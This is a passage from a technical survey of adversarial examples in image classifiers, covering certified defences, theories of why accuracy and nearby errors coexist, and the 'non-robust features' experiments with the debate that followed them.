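A certified defence proves that there are no errors within the budget, rather than searching for them. One simple method calculates the range of values each unit in the network can take. If a unit computes 2a − 3b, and the budget allows a to vary between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, the unit's output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9. Repeating this through every layer gives a range for each class's final score. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no permitted change can alter the label.

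The method errs on the safe side. It treats the inputs to each unit as if they could all take their worst values together, which is often impossible, so the ranges grow wider than they should from layer to layer. The proof may then fail for an image that is in fact safe. Certified accuracy, the share of test images with a proof, is thus a lower bound, and attacks supply the upper one:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

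If a proof covers 4,000 of 10,000 test images and the best attacks fail on 6,000, robust accuracy on all 10,000 is between 40% and 60%, and no future attack can push it below 40%.

According to Carlini and colleagues, most provable defences in 2019 worked only on networks designed to make the proof possible. Researchers could certify robustness to some small perturbations even on ImageNet, but the estimated robustness of the best defences without proofs was often orders of magnitude better. Gilmer and colleagues also list a certified defence, along with adversarial training, among the methods that increase errors on the unaltered test set.

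Carlini and colleagues add that a proof normally covers particular images and guarantees nothing about any other image. Proofs in cryptography differ in this respect, but the share of test images with a proof still estimates the share in the whole distribution, as any test score does.

The results of both proofs and attacks also depend on how much the attacker is allowed to change the image. In July 2018, the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was still unbroken under its original limit, which allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.3. Gilmer and colleagues let an attacker change the background pixels by any amount but not the digit, so that a person could still read it. The network's accuracy fell to 0%. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, using no knowledge of the network, and typically needed six attempts to cause an error.

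## Mathematical results on how high accuracy and nearby errors coexist

Szegedy and colleagues could not explain how errors could lie close to nearly every image yet hardly ever appear in a test set. Theorists have since offered several explanations, each based on assumptions about the classifier or the data that real networks and photographs meet only roughly, if at all. Competence here means dependability, or whether a classifier that labels an image correctly will still do so after a small change to the image.

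### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation, from Goodfellow and colleagues, needs only a weighted sum. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one label if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. Adding δ to the image changes the total by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + w_dδ_d,

where d is the number of pixel values. The gradient-sign step matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, or reverses them all, so that every term pushes the total the same way. The total then moves by εmd, where m is the average size of a weight.

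A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072 values. If a linear model gives each value a weight of size m = 0.01 and an attacker can change each value by up to ε = 8/255, changing one value moves the weighted sum by only 0.0003, but changing them all in the right directions moves it by about 0.96. If the attacker chose each direction at random, most of the changes would cancel out, and the sum would typically move by εm√d, or about 0.017. The aligned change has about 55 times the effect, even though each value changes by the same amount. This ratio is √d, so it rises from 28 for an MNIST digit to about 388 for a 224 by 224 colour photograph.

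Whether a shift of 0.96 changes the label depends on how far the total was from zero. Suppose each pixel of an ordinary image favours the correct label by an average amount s, so the total is smd. The attack then succeeds once ε exceeds s, however many pixels there are. High dimension matters because a classifier can pool weak evidence from thousands of pixels and so be accurate even when s is tiny.

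Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the popular designs are nearly linear over short distances. Designers choose units such as the ReLU, which passes on positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, because nearly linear networks are easier to train. The success of the one-step attack, which treats the network as if it were linear, supports this view. So does an experiment with training on noise. A maxout network trained on digits with a random change of +ε or −ε to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of gradient-sign images, compared with 89.4% for a network with no such training. Training on gradient-sign images themselves cut the error rate to 17.9%. (This is robustness to a weak attack only, as later tests with PGD made clear.)

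The argument does not show that every network must have nearby errors. A linear classifier cannot keep its output constant around each training image and also give different images different labels, but a deep network can. By the universal approximation theorem, a network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, including one that hardly changes near the data. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

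### Errors on high-dimensional spheres

A different explanation relies on the geometry of high-dimensional space and applies to every kind of classifier. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) invented a task in which every input has an unambiguous correct label. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must predict which sphere the point is on.

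A ReLU network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The attack on it was PGD, modified to return the point to its original sphere after each step. The correct label therefore could not change, and the data source could have produced every altered point. On the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. For this task, then, adversarial examples occurred within the region that real data occupy, contrary to some researchers' suggestion that they always lie outside it. The attack found no errors when the same procedure used fewer than 100 dimensions.

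The explanation begins with an odd fact about spheres. The 500 squared coordinates of a point on the inner sphere add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√500, or 0.045. Whichever direction one calls north, nearly all of the surface lies close to the equator. Suppose a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere. By a classical isoperimetric inequality, the arrangement that keeps these errors farthest from everything else is a single cap around a pole. But a cap with 1% of the surface reaches down to a height of only 0.10 above the equator, so most points are near it. In general, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

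Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √d.

Here μ is the error rate, and Φ⁻¹(q) is the number of standard deviations above the mean below which a fraction q of a normal distribution lies, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. Doubling the limit from 0.10 to 0.21 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on this task. Wherever they could measure a network's error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum for that rate, yet most points were still close to an error.

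The limit does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one of the three designs, the quadratic network, can be such a classifier. It computes a weighted sum of 500 squares and makes no errors exactly when all 500 weights lie between 0.59 and 1. With unlimited training data, every weight ended up in that range. With a million examples, well over half ended up outside it, yet the network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, because weights that were too high and too low offset each other on almost every input. When the researchers started training from a perfect solution, the network's average loss on test data fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors.

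A test set could not have revealed any of this. The classifier also reached the right answers through mostly wrong numbers, so a high score may not show that a classifier has learned the right rule. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues calculate that a similar classifier could ignore 62% of a 2,000-dimensional input and still err only about once in 100 trillion cases.

Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and for MNIST the geometric limit is much looser. The same researchers constructed a hypothetical set of errors that would cover 1% of the distribution of digits, with an average distance of 6.59 from a digit to the nearest error. An ordinary convolutional network had an error rate of only 0.7%, but the average distance was just 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore does not force errors to be this close, and a network could become far more robust without becoming more accurate.

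### Errors under random noise

Nobody can describe the distribution of photographs exactly, which makes it hard to apply such limits to them. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, got round this by studying noisy copies of one image at a time. Each copy adds an independent random amount to every pixel value, from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If a flat boundary separates the errors from the correctly labelled images, as it does for a linear classifier, and a share μ of the copies are errors, then the distance from the original image to the nearest error is

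σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

For an error rate of 1% on noisy copies, the nearest error is 2.33σ from the original image. A typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image is √3072σ, or about 55σ, from the original. With σ = 0.1, these distances are 0.23 and about 5.5. Random noise mostly moves an image parallel to the boundary, so it has to be very large to cross even a nearby one.

For classifiers with curved boundaries, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far a typical noisy copy can be from an error. If 1% of the copies are errors, at least half of the copies lie within 2.33σ of an error, whatever the classifier. The original image can still be far from any error. For example, a classifier might err only on images more than 57σ from the original. About 1% of the copies are that far out, and most of the others are within 2σ of the error region, but the original is 57σ from it.

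Ford and colleagues tested whether real networks resemble the flat case. They used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, some with ordinary training and others trained on noisy or adversarial images. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate, then used PGD to search for the error nearest the original. Most images fell close to the line that the flat-boundary formula predicts. The adversarially trained network departed from it most, with errors farther away than predicted. Searches that began from noisy copies gave distances close to the maximum the theorem allows.

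One ImageNet photograph of a panda shows roughly how well the formula fits. With σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula predicts that the nearest such error is 0.246 from the photograph, and the attack found one at 0.189, while a typical noisy copy was about 31 away. However, a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024. The flat picture is a good approximation for many images, but it does not account for every error near them.

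Ford and colleagues concluded that nearby errors are to be expected given how often these networks err under noise, and that explaining them doesn't require strange decision boundaries. They also tested several defences that Athalye and colleagues had broken, and found that none improved accuracy under noise. The designers would have had reason to doubt these defences if they had run this much less demanding test. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was an exception, because it withstood small changes even though it did no better under noise.

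Under this account, the puzzle becomes the more ordinary one of why networks misclassify noisy images that people can still recognize. Training on noisy images does not remove these errors. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 reached 99.9% accuracy on its noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images. The account also implies that average-case accuracy is some evidence about nearby errors, but only when measured on noisy images, because accuracy on clean photographs does not determine the error rate under noise.

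### When accuracy depends on weak evidence

Neither argument implies that a classifier must give up accuracy to become robust. If anything, the geometric argument suggests that making fewer errors should increase the distance from each image to the nearest error. However, *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) described data for which the two goals conflict.

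The label in their example is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. If η = 3/√d and there are 10,000 weak features, η is 0.03, and any one of them predicts the label correctly only 51.2% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of 1/√10,000, or 0.01, so it has the right sign unless chance moves it more than three standard deviations the wrong way. A classifier that uses only this average is right about 99.9% of the time.

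An attacker who can change each feature by 2η, here 0.06, can move the mean from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side. The same classifier's accuracy then falls to about 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature keeps its 95% accuracy under this attack, because a change of 0.06 cannot turn +1 into −1.

No classifier for these data can avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. In 5% of ordinary inputs the strong feature is wrong, so it indicates one label while the weak features indicate the other. Following the strong feature in these inputs produces an error, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can do so in at most a fifth of them. An attacker can create the same disagreement in the other 95% of inputs by shifting the weak features. The classifier cannot tell these attacked inputs from ordinary inputs with the same disagreement, so it follows the strong feature,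 which is now correct, in at most a fifth of them too. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most a fifth of 95%, or 19%. At 96% ordinary accuracy the limit is 76%. More training data would not help, because the most accurate possible classifier for these data is itself not robust.

Tsipras and colleagues offered this as an explanation of why adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy. With few training examples, they found, it could raise accuracy, especially on MNIST, but with the full datasets it lowered it. They also trained linear classifiers on MNIST and saw accuracy rise and robustness fall as they added pixels with weaker links to the label. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found a similar pattern across 18 ImageNet networks. On its fitted curve, the L-infinity distance to an error shrinks by almost two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. That is a correlation among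 networks that differ in many respects, so it cannot show that accuracy itself was the cause. (Whether photographs really contain useful but fragile features is a question for experiments on datasets.)

Ford and colleagues saw no contradiction between such findings and the geometric limits. Error rates may set an upper limit on robustness that current networks have not reached, and below that limit accuracy and robustness can still move in opposite directions.

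### Data that allow both

The conflict in this example arises because the two classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether image classes also overlap. In four datasets, they measured the L-infinity distance from each image to the nearest training image of another class. The datasets included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of ImageNet classes).

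| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Attacker's budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

These figures leave out a handful of duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy images. In every row the distance is more than twice the budget, which is enough for a perfect classifier to exist. Suppose images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an image by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so the label stays the same. For the CIFAR-10 training images, r is 0.106, over three times the usual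 budget. Yang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off is not inherent in image classification. They pointed out that the classes in Tsipras and colleagues' example are not separated in this way, because normal distributions extend indefinitely.

A classifier can also be both accurate and robust on the spheres. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that produces a nearly perfect classifier for them even under attack, although labelling each point by its nearest training example fails on the outer sphere.

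The proof for separated data requires the distance to every possible image of a class, including those that nobody has taken. If only the training images are available, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which has no such guarantee on new images. The networks that Yang and colleagues trained show that training may not find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. On MNIST, one network reached 99.59% accuracy without an attack, compared with an ordinary network's 99.51%, and 98.73% under a ten-step PGD attack. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scored 93.8% without an attack and 0% under attack, while their most robust network scored 84.7% and 52.3%. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network withstood the attack on about 93% of its training images but only 43.5% of test images. That gap looks more like a failure of learning than a conflict between accuracy and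 robustness.

### Network size and random weights

Other results concern the networks themselves. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) related a network's robustness to its number of parameters, the values adjusted in training. They measured robustness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest ratio of a change in output to the change in input that causes it. If outputs of 1 and −1 stand for the two labels, moving the output from 1 to 0 takes a change in the input of at least 1/L, so a small L guarantees some robustness.

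Their law applies when the labels are partly random, even given the image, and the network fits its training data more closely than this randomness would allow any true rule to do. It also requires the images to come from an isoperimetric distribution, one in which any smooth function takes nearly the same value almost everywhere, or from a mixture of such distributions. The parameters must not be enormous. Then, leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors,

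L ≥ √(nd / p),

for n training examples, d dimensions and p parameters. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and its 3,072 dimensions, 50,000 parameters give an L of at least about 55. Getting down to L = 1 takes about 154 million.

The proof bounds the chance that one fixed smooth function fits random labels. Such a function is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can hardly match labels that keep switching between 1 and −1, and the chance that it fits all n of them is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L² for any of them to have a fair chance of fitting. The bound is nearly the best possible, because about nd parameters are enough to store every training image with its label and build a smooth bump around each.

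That construction memorises the training data and need not classify new images well, so the law is not about robust accuracy on a test set. Bubeck and Sellke call the connection between the law and robust test accuracy a "fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) begins to address it, but its bounds concern the difference between robust training loss and robust test loss and do not predict a particular network's robust accuracy. The Lipschitz constant also measures only the function's steepest slope anywhere in the input space. A function with a large constant can still fit the data and be almost flat nearly everywhere, with the steep part where few images lie.

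The size of the bound also depends heavily on the isoperimetric assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops that assumption and obtains a bound of √(n/p), which does not depend on the dimension. For a network with 50,000 parameters trained on CIFAR-10, this bound is 1, while the original law gives 55. The paper's other bound, n^(1/d), holds for a network of any size but is only 1.004 for CIFAR-10.

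Bubeck and Sellke roughly compared their law with practice, and called the comparison highly speculative. On MNIST, robust accuracy in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues jumped from about 10% to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. The law suggests that between 1 and 10 million are needed, assuming that digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways. For ImageNet, they estimated that robust networks would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the robustly trained networks of 2021 had at most about a billion. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the law to weaker assumptions about the data. It also cites a proof that one family of models, random features, stays non-robust however large it becomes, so size may be necessary but not sufficient.

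*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) proves that a small change to an input can change the label given by most convolutional networks, the usual type for images. "Most" refers to networks with random weights, before any training. The theorem covers networks with a fixed number of layers, widths that do not grow much from layer to layer, two output labels, and a smooth activation function, which excludes the ordinary ReLU. For any given input with no entry larger than 1, at least 95% of these networks change their label after a single gradient step whose length does not grow with the number of entries. If most entries are well away from zero, this length is on the order of ‖x‖/√d, where ‖x‖ is the Euclidean length of the input and d is the number of entries. For 3,072 entries of size 0.5, the input has a length of about 28 and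 the step a length of about 0.5, multiplied by a constant that depends on the network's design.

The proof is a version of the linear argument. With high probability, the output starts close to zero, and the gradient is not too small and barely changes nearby. If the output starts at 1 and the gradient has length 2 and changes by at most a third of that length, moving a distance of 1 against the gradient lowers the output by at least 4/3 and flips the label. Researchers had already proved similar results for random fully connected networks. An untrained network has no meaningful accuracy, so this theorem cannot explain how accuracy and nearby errors coexist after training. It does show that sensitivity to small changes exists before training, so training would have to remove it.

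### Whether nearby errors are inevitable

Some theorems prove that adversarial examples are inevitable for certain data distributions. Ford and colleagues cite work by Fawzi, Mahloujifar and Dohmatob that proves limits on how robust any classifier with some test error can be. The proofs use concentration of measure, the tendency of high-dimensional distributions to crowd together, as points on a sphere do near the equator. According to Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, one of these results applies even to perfect classifiers on the data it considers. Such proofs need an exact description of the data, so they usually deal with simple artificial distributions.

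The standard objection is that people seem to be both accurate and robust, since they recognise objects well and hardly notice the changes that mislead networks. Tsipras and colleagues replied that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, perhaps because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. On this view, people are like the classifier that relies on the strong feature alone, so their robustness is consistent with a trade-off. The reply works only if the networks' extra accuracy comes from such features. It also implies that robustness lowers accuracy by the difference between people and the best networks, which is a much weaker claim than that accurate classifiers must have errors everywhere.

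Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists, it may be impossible to learn from the available data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) proves that for a training set of any size, there are tasks on which a perfectly robust classifier exists and an accurate one is easy to learn, but no method can learn a classifier that is both accurate and robust. The robust rule in the proof is an arbitrary list of yes-or-no answers, one for each corner of a high-dimensional cube. A cube in 30 dimensions has over a billion corners, and seeing the answers for a million of them gives no information about the rest. Photographs are surely less arbitrary, since people can recognise new ones. The separation between classes that Yang and colleagues measured is therefore good evidence that nearby errors are not inevitable for these datasets and perturbation sizes, but it does not show that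 50,000 labelled photographs are enough to learn a robust classifier.

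## Dataset experiments on whether the perturbations carry predictive features

Tsipras and colleagues constructed synthetic data in which a classifier got its high accuracy from faint patterns that an attacker could reverse. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues looked for such patterns in real photographs. They altered the training images, trained new networks on them in the standard way, and tested those networks on the unaltered test set. The results mainly concern whether a high-scoring classifier uses the features that people use.

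### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. One feature might measure how furry the picture looks, and another might measure a faint speckle that no person would notice. They rescale each feature to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. For two classes with labels y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

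E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

and robustly useful if

E[ min over permitted δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature tends to have the same sign as the label on ordinary images, but an attacker can break or reverse that correlation.

Suppose the fur feature is always +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of images. Its usefulness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If a permitted change can shift it by at most 0.1, its usefulness under attack is still 0.7. The speckle feature matches the label in 95% of images, so its usefulness is 0.9, but a permitted change can shift it by 2, so its usefulness under attack is −1.1. Ordinary training gives more weight to features that reduce errors on the training images, so it would weight the speckle more than the fur.

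Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case where the preference for a fragile pattern can be calculated. The two classes follow normal distributions with opposite means and the same variances. If the coordinates are independent, the most accurate classifier weights each one by its mean divided by its variance. For example, if one coordinate has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, and another has a mean of 0.1 and a variance of 0.0025, their weights are 1 and 40. This classifier is right 98.7% of the time, but the centre of each class is only 0.125 from the decision boundary, even though the two centres are about 2 apart.

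According to their theorem, adversarial training produces the classifier one would get if each variance σ² were instead

σ²/2 + 1/λ + √(σ²/λ + σ⁴/4),

where λ falls as the attacker's budget grows. With λ = 10, the two variances become 1.19 and 0.117, and the weights become 0.84 and 0.85. Each centre is now 0.77 from the boundary, and accuracy has fallen to 86%. (The theorem covers small budgets and a slightly simplified attacker.) Such a loss is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe similar data for which a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists, and ordinary training misses it because a fragile feature also helps.

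### A training set rebuilt from a robust network's features

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. They began with a network that they had adversarially trained against changes with an L2 norm of up to 0.5. Spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image, a change of that size shifts each value by about two shades out of 256. The network's output layer combines the numbers from the layer before it into a score for each class, so those numbers are in effect the features that the robust network uses.

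For each training image x, say a frog, they picked another training image at random, perhaps a truck. They then adjusted the truck's pixels over 1,000 small steps to solve

minimise over x′: ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂,

where g(x) is the robust network's list of numbers for the frog. The adjusted picture went into the new training set with the label "frog". It contains roughly what the robust network responds to in the frog. Everything else in it comes from the truck, and since they had picked the truck without regard to the label, those remains should not help a new network to predict it.

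They then trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way, without attacks. As a control, they used the same procedure to build another training set from an ordinary network's list of numbers. All scores below are for the normal CIFAR-10 test images.

| Training images and method | Accuracy without attack | Attack with L2 norm up to 0.25 | Attack with L2 norm up to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
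| Original images, ordinary training | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Original images, adversarial training | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network, ordinary training | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt from an ordinary network, ordinary training | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |

Changing only the training images raised accuracy under the weaker attack from 4.5% to 48.2%, so the fragility of ordinary networks cannot come entirely from their design and training. Attacks of up to 2,500 steps hardly lowered this accuracy, and networks of other designs showed the same pattern.

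The robustness was still far below that of adversarial training, and later tests made the gap look wider. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) repeated the procedure in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* and attacked the resulting networks with AutoAttack. Accuracy was 18.9% at an L2 norm of 0.5, not far below the original figure, but the networks showed only limited robustness when every pixel value could change by up to 4/255. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) also replicated the procedure in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured 2.0% accuracy with a budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. These per-pixel-value budgets are harsher than the original budget, since changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of 1.7. Even so, removing some fragile features from the data does not by itself produce a network that withstands strong attacks.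 Crawford and colleagues conclude that the rebuilt images still contain non-robust features.

### Images relabelled with the wrong class

The better-known experiment instead tried to leave only the non-robust features to learn from. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10 and chose a target class for each training image. They used 100 steps of PGD to alter the image so that the network would assign it to that class, limiting the perturbation to an L2 norm of 0.5, and then labeled the altered image with the target class. A photograph of a cat that the network now classified as a deer was labeled "deer" in the new training set, though a person would still see a cat. They trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on normal photographs with their correct labels.

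One version used a random target class for each image. The other used a fixed target for each class, the next class in the dataset's list, so all the cats were labeled "deer" and all the dogs were labeled "frog".

| Labels in the training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels, unaltered images | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
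| Fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. (The ImageNet figures are harder to compare with guessing, since the task has nine classes and more than half of the ImageNet categories merged into them are dogs.)

If the perturbations had only exploited accidental blind spots in the old network, the new network could have learned to recognise traces of those blind spots. This would not have helped it classify unaltered photographs, where such traces have no connection to the label. Its score on those photographs therefore suggests that the perturbation which made the old network classify a cat as a deer contained something that also occurs in real pictures of deer.

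The fixed-target version is the stronger test because the visible content of the images misleads the new network. With random targets, what a person sees in an image has almost no relation to its label, so it neither helps nor hurts much. With fixed targets, an easy visible rule fits the training labels, such as labeling whatever looks like a cat "deer". A network that learned this rule would label real cats "deer" and get nearly every test image wrong. It can do well on the test set only by learning from the perturbations despite the visible rule.

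Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the new network had learned to predict the correct labels or to follow the visible rule. It gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the label predicted by the visible rule for 16.2%. They also built fixed-target images by attacking an adversarially trained network, which should have few non-robust features to exploit. A network trained on those images gave the correct label for only 5.8% of test images and followed the visible rule for 65.5%. So the attack on the ordinary network had added information about the target class that the attack on the robust network mostly had not.

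An ordinary network's test score can thus come partly from real patterns in photographs that people do not use. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that the network recognizes objects as people do. The finding also complicates Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison with a Potemkin village, because these patterns predict the correct labels of new photographs. A classifier that uses them is competent in the modest sense that it is reliable on similar data.

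The 43.7% measures how accurate a network can be after learning from small, artificially added amounts of these patterns in images whose visible content suggested a different label. It does not measure how much of an ordinary network's 95.3% accuracy depends on them. An ordinary network sees both kinds of feature agree with the label in nearly every training image, so it may rely on the fragile ones either more or less than this experiment suggests.

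The result may also explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks trained on separate samples from the same source would tend to learn the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses a pattern for one should often reverse it for the other. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on fixed-target images made with a ResNet-50, a common image network. The designs that then classified normal test images more accurately were also more susceptible to adversarial examples transferred from the ResNet-50.

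### Visible features that leak into the perturbations

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a set of comments on these experiments, with replies. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that some of the accuracy might come from ordinary, robust features. A perturbation towards "deer" could make an image slightly more deer-like in ways people would recognise if the effect were larger, and a network might learn from that.

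Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point and gave an example in which a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. If the new labels are random, the feature's average agreement with them rises from 0 to 0.1 after the attack, so a network can learn a correct rule from a tiny visible change. If all cats are relabeled as dogs and all dogs as cats, the agreement moves only from −1 to −0.9, so a network that relies on the feature would still learn the wrong rule.

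Goh measured the leak with ten features that he took from a linear classifier and could prove were robust to small changes. A new linear classifier using only these features scored 23.5% on the normal CIFAR-10 test set when trained on the random-target images, and 6.8%, worse than guessing, when trained on the fixed-target images. The 23.5% is a weak lower bound, because more complex robust features might reveal further leakage. Goh compared it with a total accuracy of 88%, but that figure matches the Restricted ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%. Leakage could therefore explain more of the random-target result than his comparison implies. He found no leakage in the fixed-target images and thought it plausible that non-robust features produced most of the accuracy from training on them. Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had designed the fixed-target version largely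 to rule out leakage.

*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) showed a separate problem with the definition of a non-robust feature by mixing two features. Suppose r is a robust feature with a usefulness of 0.8, and n is unrelated to the label but easy for an attacker to shift by 1. The mixture 0.6r + 0.8n has a usefulness of 0.48. Under attack this falls to −0.32 even if r does not change, so the mixture counts as useful and non-robust although its fragile part, n, does not predict the label.

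This objection does not apply to the fixed-target experiment. An attack on such a mixture would change only n, and r would still indicate the original class. A new network would then learn to connect r with the wrong label and fail the normal test, but the networks in the experiment did not fail. Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the experiments support a stronger claim than the definition expresses and that a better definition is needed. Goh described finding one as an open problem.

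Another comment, by Eric Wallace, suggested that the new network might be copying the old one, a process called distillation. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the effect also appears when the new network has a different design, so it cannot be copying the old network's weights. If it copies the old network's features instead, those features must predict the labels of normal photographs, or the new network would not score well. This reply seems right, because copying explains how the information reached the new network but not why it was correct about photographs that neither network had seen.

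### Perturbations without useful features

A more serious challenge came from adversarial examples that contain no such information. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, trained a network to attack and ten further networks from different random starts. His attack looked for a change that made the first network choose the target class while the other ten still gave the correct label:

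minimise loss(f, x + δ, target) + average over i of loss(fᵢ, x + δ, correct label).

The second term discourages changes that would push networks in general toward predicting the target class. Nakkiran tested the resulting images on a newly trained network that had not been used to make them. He then repeated the fixed-target experiment with images from his own attack and from ordinary PGD.

| Attack and norm | Success on the attacked network | Success on a fresh network | Correct labels after training on the images | Shifted labels after training on the images |
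|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His perturbations worked almost every time on the network they were made for and almost never on another. A new network trained on the perturbed images learned practically nothing about the true classes. It learned to match what the images visibly showed to their assigned labels, so it called cats "deer". An attacker can therefore cause errors with small changes to an image that do not depend on patterns useful to other networks.

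Nakkiran's results for ordinary PGD also qualify the original result, though this has been less noticed. With the L-infinity attack, the new network's predictions matched the visible rule more often than the correct label, 40.4% against 23.7%. With the L2 attack, they matched the correct label only slightly more often, even though Nakkiran's perturbation limit of 2.5 was five times the original. Ilyas and colleagues had found a much heavier reliance on the fragile features, 43.7% against 16.2%. In both studies the perturbations carry information about the target class, but how much a network relies on that information over visible features seems to depend on the attack and the training.

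Nakkiran also constructed a dataset in which, he argued, no fragile feature exists. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear rule stays correct when each pixel changes by up to 0.9. He trained a network on 10,000 of these images until it reproduced 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the training images was robust.

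To reproduce the wrong labels, the network had to change its output sharply between very similar images, which made it vulnerable to small perturbations. Overfitting alone can therefore cause adversarial examples, although Szegedy and colleagues had shown that one network's peculiarities could not explain all the adversarial examples they found.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never claimed every adversarial example is a feature. They distinguished adversarial examples that exploit meaningless sensitivities in a network from those that reverse patterns useful for classifying normal images. They claimed only that the second kind exists, and that repairing defects in networks will therefore not remove all adversarial examples. The revised paper says that other causes are possible and cites Nakkiran's construction. Its title still suggests a stronger claim, and Nakkiran reported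 that many readers had understood the paper that way. He concluded that both kinds exist and that ordinary PGD finds features.

Engstrom and colleagues also drew support from Nakkiran's results. His attack produced perturbations that neither transferred between models nor carried information a model could learn from, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared predictive patterns.

### Usefulness for other learning tasks

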